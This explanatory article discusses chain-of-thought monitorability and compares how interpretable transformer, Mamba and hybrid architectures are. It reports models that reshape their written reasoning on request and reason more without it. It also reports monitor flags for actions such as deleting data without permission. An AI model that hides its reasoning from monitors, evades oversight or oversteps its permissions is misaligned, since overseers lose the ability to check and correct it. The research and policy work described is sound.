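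OpenAI also measured how well models can control their own reasoning when a user asks them to, for example by writing it all in lower-case letters. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. This is a warning sign because a model that can reshape its reasoning on request might also do so without being asked. However, OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is also one of the best models it has tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning.

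Models can also do more without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time without a chain of thought, measured by how long the task takes a person. That length is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but it could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour because Astra solved so much of the test set. The same team's median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, had been that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

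OpenAI relates this to an estimate from the UK AI Security Institute that the time horizon may have grown about tenfold. The forum post on Astra's architecture offers a rule of thumb from open models, in which 1.3 times as many layers doubles the time horizon. Growing tenfold takes about 3.3 doublings, and so about

$$1.3^{3.3} \approx 2.4$$

times the depth. That falls within the range of two to three times that Sheffield and colleagues consider possible for Astra compared with the models just before it. Extra depth could therefore explain the jump. But the post's author has little confidence in the exact rule and expects loops to help less than new layers would. Better training could explain the jump as well.

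OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain why Astra controls its reasoning so much better. That statement doesn't cover the increase in what Astra can do without reasoning, which the company says is correlated with the increase in control. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) attributes the wider decline in monitoring to other causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, which makes it harder to separate out the reasoning that developers leave unsupervised. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining makes them more capable without reasoning.

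If Pachocki is right, reasoning is already becoming less readable, and keeping the ordinary transformer wouldn't be enough to prevent that. Keeping it would still matter, because a design with a long hidden path could make reasoning even harder to read.

OpenAI released Astra partly because it respected safety restrictions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, the company's monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. A model could also get fewer flags because it is harder to monitor, but many of the serious flags are for actions, such as deleting data without permission, that a monitor can see even if the model writes nothing about them.

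### What developers could disclose

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took a position on such designs in January 2026, before the dispute. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers, all else equal, to prefer architectures that need a written chain of thought for long reasoning until interpretability tools can offer similar insight. The "all else equal" condition greatly weakens this advice, since developers would adopt a looped or full-bandwidth design because it performs better for its cost.

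A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked companies for regular, externally verified reports. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that never leave the company. Outsiders wouldn't have to see a model's design to verify the reports. Interviews with employees and a way for them to report false statements could be enough.

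The reports would give each model's opaque serial depth, perhaps as a multiple of an open model's depth calculated the same way, to avoid comparing figures from methods that count operations differently. Redwood Research also suggests measuring whether a new design raises a model's ability without written reasoning by more than its overall ability would predict. This second measure would show a jump like Astra's whatever its cause, which a depth figure would not.

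*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* calls for evidence about written reasoning on four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much reading the reasoning helps them do so. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four.

People who want firmer commitments disagree about what to commit to. In the forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, one commenter argues that monitorability tests alone will overestimate safety, and suggests that companies make commitments about both test results and architecture. Geoffrey Irving, quoted in the post on Astra, has asked specialists in circuit complexity about one architectural limit, a cap on depth. So far they agree that a cap is of little use unless it is very low.

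OpenAI has accepted part of this agenda in general terms. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, promised more details of Astra's architecture, and Axios quotes him as saying that the company has been talking to outside organisations about "potential concrete standards". OpenAI states in the system card that it won't accept further loss of monitoring beyond an unspecified limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

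### Turning the hidden channel off

The full-bandwidth transformer would be well suited to testing how much reasoning moves out of the text, because the same weights can run with or without the feedback. Wang and colleagues found that the feedback improves results on maths and coding. Researchers could choose problems that need many steps, run the model both ways, and use a monitor to look for each necessary step in the text. If the feedback produced more correct answers while fewer of the steps appeared in the text, the model would be doing part of its reasoning in the vectors.

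Researchers could then restrict the vectors as Engels and colleagues did, allowing through only a blend of a few likely tokens. If the improvement remained, a person could probably read most of what mattered. If it disappeared, the vectors would contain something that a few tokens can't express, and researchers would need other tools to translate it.

To measure how much information DiffusionGemma's drafts add, a still-missing experiment would compare two monitors on problems whose whole solution fits within 256 tokens. One monitor would receive only the final text, and the other would also receive the drafts.

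Only OpenAI can run the corresponding test on Astra. If the model does loop, the company could train versions with different numbers of loops and compare them at equal overall ability and reasoning length. It would have to repeat the comparison after reinforcement learning, because Astra's control over its reasoning grew especially during that stage.

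## What would show that one architecture is more interpretable than another

Two architectures usually differ in many ways at once, and people who compare them often measure different things. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026), a survey from August 2026, gives each of 21 designs a single interpretability score out of 10. The standard transformer and Mamba-2 each score 6, and Mamba scores 5.

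### A mark out of ten

Singh awarded all the marks alone, using published research and a written scale. A design gets 4 or 5 if researchers can partly analyse its internal representations but can attribute little to particular components. It gets 6 or 7 if they can say what some components do and have probes or similar tools for some models. A 10 would require causal evidence about every relevant component. The highest mark in the survey is an 8, for an image model.

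The transformer gets 6 because anyone can look at its attention weights, even though nobody can yet say what every head does. Mamba gets 5 because its hidden state has no such weights, and Mamba-2 gets 6 because of its formal connection to attention. But Ali and colleagues had already derived a table of attention-like weights from the first Mamba, so that connection is a weak reason to score the two versions differently.

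The gap is also within Singh's own margin of error, which is one point either way on each mark. If errors of −1, 0 and +1 are equally likely for both the transformer and Mamba, the marks are equal in two of the nine combinations and Mamba's is higher in one, so the transformer loses its lead a third of the time.

Singh acknowledges that the marks mainly reflect how many tools and theories exist for a design. A good new tool could therefore raise Mamba's mark without any change to Mamba. State-space models are newer, and fewer people have built tools for them. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* notes the same imbalance in steering, where researchers have many effective methods for transformers but few practical results for state-space models.

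Singh recommends that future studies report separately on the share of components with a known role, the available tools, the formal theory, and the causal tests. This would be more useful than a single score, which could give the same rating to an architecture with excellent tools but no analysed components and one with poor tools but many analysed components.

A design also scores higher on the scale if its attention weights are visible. That makes sense only if the weights help explain what the model does, and Singh warns that they often don't.

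### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a network's predictions. They used recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and then combined the results with a single attention layer. One network gave a scathing film review a probability of 0.01 of being positive, and its attention weights favoured the word "waste", which suggested that this word was largely responsible. Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the network fixed and found different attention weights that favoured "was" instead, and the network still gave 0.01.

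Attention weights can change without affecting the output when the vectors they mix are similar. For example, if two words both have the value 5, their weighted average is 5 whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. In a recurrent network, the vector at "was" can already contain information about "waste" because the network processes the whole review before it applies attention.

Jain and Wallace also compared each word's attention weight with how sensitive the prediction was to that word. On one collection of film reviews, the two rankings had a correlation (Kendall's τ) of about 0.37, meaning they agreed on the order of a little over two thirds of word pairs, compared with half for guessing. With a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention layer, the correlation was about 0.65, or agreement on 83% of pairs. So attention weights are more informative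 when earlier layers have done little to mix information between words. This suggests they are less informative in transformers, whose vectors already combine several tokens by the second layer.

*Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes a related experiment by Serrano and Smith. Setting the highest attention weight to zero often left the prediction unchanged, although words with the highest weights generally mattered more than those with the lowest.

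Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention can be one explanation without being the only one. They froze the attention weights of trained networks and used them to guide a simpler model. Substitute weights like those Jain and Wallace found did poorly on this test, so the original weights apparently contained useful information that the substitutes lacked. But on some datasets, giving every word the same weight worked about as well as using the trained weights, so attention can explain little there.

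By 2022 the dispute was large enough that Bibal, Cardon and colleagues published an introduction to it, *Is Attention Explanation?* In 2024, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* still found no definitive theoretical support for either side.

Recent work gives more reasons for caution about using attention weights to explain a model's behavior. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a token can have a large weight and little effect if its value vector is small. For example, a token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 10 contributes 1. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines a model that sometimes used a word after an instruction not to. In the cases where the pull toward the word was strongest, the model put 1.2% of its attention on the forbidden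 word when it avoided the word and 1.1% when it used it. It put 0.6% on "Do not" in both cases. These averages over all heads don't explain the failures, though a few heads could still behave differently.

A design should get credit for visible weights only when tests show that the weights help explain the model's predictions. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses attention to pick out the sentences in a legal case that explain a prediction, then removes them to see whether the prediction changes. The weights that researchers reconstruct for Mamba should have to pass such tests too. Endy and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they cut connections out of Mamba's table.

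### Measuring the same thing in both models

Interventions can mislead too, especially when comparing architectures. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small transformers, Mamba models and older recurrent networks on tasks that require tracking a changing state, and fine-tuned Mamba and Pythia models with 130 to 410 million parameters. Jiang used probes to find where each model stored the answer, then removed what the probes had found to test whether the model depended on it.

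The probe and the intervention have to use the same vector, which is easy to get wrong. A common implementation of Mamba returns each layer's output and the residual stream separately, before adding them. If the stream is 5 and the layer's output is 3, the stream after the layer is 8, but the code returns 5. A researcher who trains a probe on the 5 and then changes the 8 is comparing two different quantities. Lowering the 8 to 6 requires changing the layer's output from 3 to 1. In Jiang's measurements, the wrong vector differed from the right one by 31% in the middle of the network and by more than 90% at either end. Pythia's code has a similar problem at the last layer, where it returns the vector after rescaling it.

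A probe can also pick out a direction that contains almost no variation. Researchers often rescale activations before training a probe, so that every number varies equally. Suppose one number normally varies by about 10 and another by about 0.1, and the probe gives each a weight of 1 after rescaling. Converting back to the original units divides each weight by the size of that number's variation, giving 0.1 and 10. The probe's direction then lies almost entirely along the second number, so removing that direction hardly changes the activations. The model's output could stay much the same even if the model relied heavily on the first number.

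This happened with the pretrained Mamba on parity, the task of determining whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. The probe's direction varied no more than a random one, and removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.02%.

Another common practice is to report the effect of removing the probe's direction at the layer where the probe works best, but several layers may tie. On a task about nested brackets, probes of Jiang's small Mamba were perfect at more than one layer. In some training runs layer 2 was chosen as the best, and removing the direction there eliminated 12 to 14% of the model's accuracy above chance. In others layer 3 was chosen, and removal had no effect. Averaging over the runs would make Mamba look erratic, although the difference came only from how ties were broken. Jiang instead takes the earliest layer within half a percentage point of the best.

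Even without these mistakes, removing one direction usually leaves the information in place. If a model stores the answer $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, a probe may use only the first copy. Removing that copy leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read the second copy perfectly. When Jiang trained new probes after removing a direction, the new probes were nearly as accurate as the original ones.

Jiang therefore kept removing directions until no linear probe did better than guessing or the procedure reached a preset limit. On parity, Pythia lost 71% of its accuracy above chance and Mamba lost 89%, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Removing single directions had suggested that neither model depended much on the information the probes detected. The difference between 71% and 89% is weak evidence about architecture, because results varied widely between training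 runs and the procedure removed everything a linear probe could detect in only 4 of 16 runs with pretrained models.

### What understanding a model would consist in

Researchers also have to decide what kind of explanation to look for, which careful measurement doesn't settle. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system, and Kelly applies them to language models in *Beyond Pattern Matching*. The computational level describes the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level describes the representations and procedures it uses, and the implementation level describes how its parts carry these out.

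| Level | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Predict what followed the same token earlier | The same |
| Algorithmic | Store each token with the one before it, then look the pair up | Much the same, but it stores the pair one token later |
| Implementation | Two attention heads in different layers | A short convolution and a recurrent state in the same layer |

Architecture largely determines the bottom row, can influence the middle row and doesn't affect the top row. Two people can therefore agree on every experimental result and still disagree about how interpretable Mamba is, because one wants to know the algorithm and the other wants to identify a specific component.

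Kelly argues that we know least about the middle level, the algorithm, and that knowing the implementation isn't enough to identify it. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that without further interpretation, one can only call the vectors the representations and the forward pass the algorithm, which is true of every network and explains nothing. Behavioural tests are the easiest to apply across architectures because, as *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) notes, they need no access to the internals. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) proposes borrowing methods from cognitive science for every level. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) holds that full understanding requires all three levels, though a single study may not manage to cover them together.

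In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) calls for explanations of AI systems that are more like the ones we give of people. A list of active concepts doesn't show how the concepts combine, so a monitor that relies on one can't tell who is deceiving whom. Even a complete proposition, such as that an earthquake has happened, doesn't show whether the system believes it or wants it to be true.

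Chalmers proposes thought logging, in which one system records another's beliefs, desires and credences (degrees of belief) over time. A log for a chess program might list the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. No log could include everything, because a system that believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. A practical log would have to record only active or important judgements.

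Such a log needs a theory of what gives an internal state its content, because activations aren't labelled with what they represent. Most theories appeal to information, use or both. Millière and Buckner require an activation to carry information about a feature and also influence behaviour. Either test alone can leave the content undetermined. For example, if every cat in the training text is furry, information alone can't determine whether a vector represents cats or fur. Chalmers adds that information works less well for abstract ideas such as democracy. Probes are also limited because they rely on labels for what is true, which help identify beliefs but not obviously goals.

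Chalmers' proposal doesn't favour any architecture. It doesn't require a language of thought, and its definitions are deliberately broad enough that even a thermostat counts as representing one temperature and aiming at another. But architecture does affect how hard the log would be to write. A model with a written chain of thought already produces sentences, though they may be incomplete or unfaithful, whereas a model that reasons in hidden vectors would need all of those vectors translated into sentences.

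A less ambitious aim is to find out whether a model has a single internal basis for many related answers. The philosopher Martin Davies called this tacit knowledge in 1990. It requires more than behaving as if one followed a rule, but the rule doesn't have to be written down anywhere. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) illustrates it with a network that answers "Paris" to many questions about where the Eiffel Tower is. If those answers have a common cause, changing it should change them all, whereas if the network has memorised each answer separately, changing one should leave the others the same.

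Davies also required that the inputs and outputs have meanings, and that inputs with the same meaning share some property that triggers the common cause. Davies thought neural networks fail this last condition, because their pattern for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that a transformer's embedding layer gives similar words similar vectors, and that this is enough for the model to process them along similar paths.

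Architecture matters on this account, but it doesn't separate transformers from Mamba, because both start with fixed embeddings. It is less clear whether models have such common causes. Budding relies on work by Meng and colleagues, who edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city and found that the change carried over to paraphrases. But Chalmers cites evidence that such edits work in only one direction. After an edit that places the tower in Rome, the model still doesn't complete a prompt such as "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

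Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three grades of understanding that a model itself might have, each of which gives researchers something different to look for:

- Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures.
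- State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts and keeps them up to date. A transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello kept track of all 64 squares, and changing its internal record of the board changed its moves to match.
- Principled understanding replaces many memorised facts with a rule. A small transformer learned to add numbers that wrap around at 113 by treating them as rotations, so that 55 + 71 goes once around the circle and stops at 13.

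Large models often have no single rule for a task. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines a rough estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of the final digits to get 95. Beckmann and Queloz hypothesize that the transformer may encourage such parallel mechanisms because its many heads and neurons all add contributions. If so, architecture would affect how long a complete explanation has to be. But Mamba also has thousands of channels that contribute to a shared stream. Training matters too, since the small transformer learned its rule only when training penalized large weights.

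### Designing a fair comparison

A fair comparison can start, like the test for long texts, with a transformer, a hybrid and a recurrent model that are trained on the same data and equally skilled. The models should also be the same size, and researchers should train each one several times. Matching for skill can change the result. In one of Jiang's experiments, a difference between models trained for different tasks disappeared when they were compared at equal accuracy.

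The comparison needs several tasks because a result from one task can reverse on another. On parity, Jiang's probes could read the answer well in Mamba only at the last layer, while in the transformer it became clearer gradually. On nested brackets, the answer was readable from the start in the transformer and developed gradually in Mamba. The effect of removing a component also varies by task. Removing Mamba's short convolution lowered accuracy by 12.6 points on a task about rearranging three objects and by 6.8 points on parity, but had no clear effect on brackets.

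Investigators should spend the same amount of time and computing power on each model, with some reserved for building missing tools. They would then have to describe what they found and use it to predict each model's answers to new questions, including its mistakes, and the effects of changing a component.

Some models are easy to predict from their behaviour alone, so the score should measure what the explanation adds. Let $a$ be the share of correct predictions by people who have the explanation, and $b$ the share by people who have seen only the model's earlier answers. A suitable score is

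$$\text{gain} = \frac{a-b}{1-b}.$$

If an explanation raises people's accuracy at predicting a model's behavior from 70% to 85%, it removes half of their errors, a gain of 0.5. If an explanation of a second model raises accuracy from 88% to 90%, the gain is only 0.17, even though people predict the second model better. A difference in gain between architectures would count only if it were clearly larger than the difference between two training runs of the same architecture.

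Arora and colleagues' recall experiments on seven architectures come close to this design, but the models differed greatly in skill, and the experiments were meant to explain why some architectures succeed and others fail. Jiang's small transformer and Mamba models each had about 830,000 parameters, and the study covers three tasks with random controls. However, it measures where information is readable and needed, and doesn't produce explanations that people could use.

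Of the studies of language models, the one by Wang and colleagues comes closest to the comparison needed. It used models trained on the same text and of nearly the same size, and it looked for a circuit as well as similar features. Endy and colleagues accounted for differences in skill by using only prompts that every model in their main comparison completed correctly. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* gives both models the same 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, but its Mamba model has nearly twice as many parameters as its Pythia model. It also measures which features are active together without changing any of them.

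Gao and colleagues used their bracket circuit to correctly predict mistakes that nobody had yet seen, a test that these comparisons between architectures leave out. The next step would be to have investigators study the same bracket task in a transformer, a hybrid and Mamba, and predict where each model will fail.
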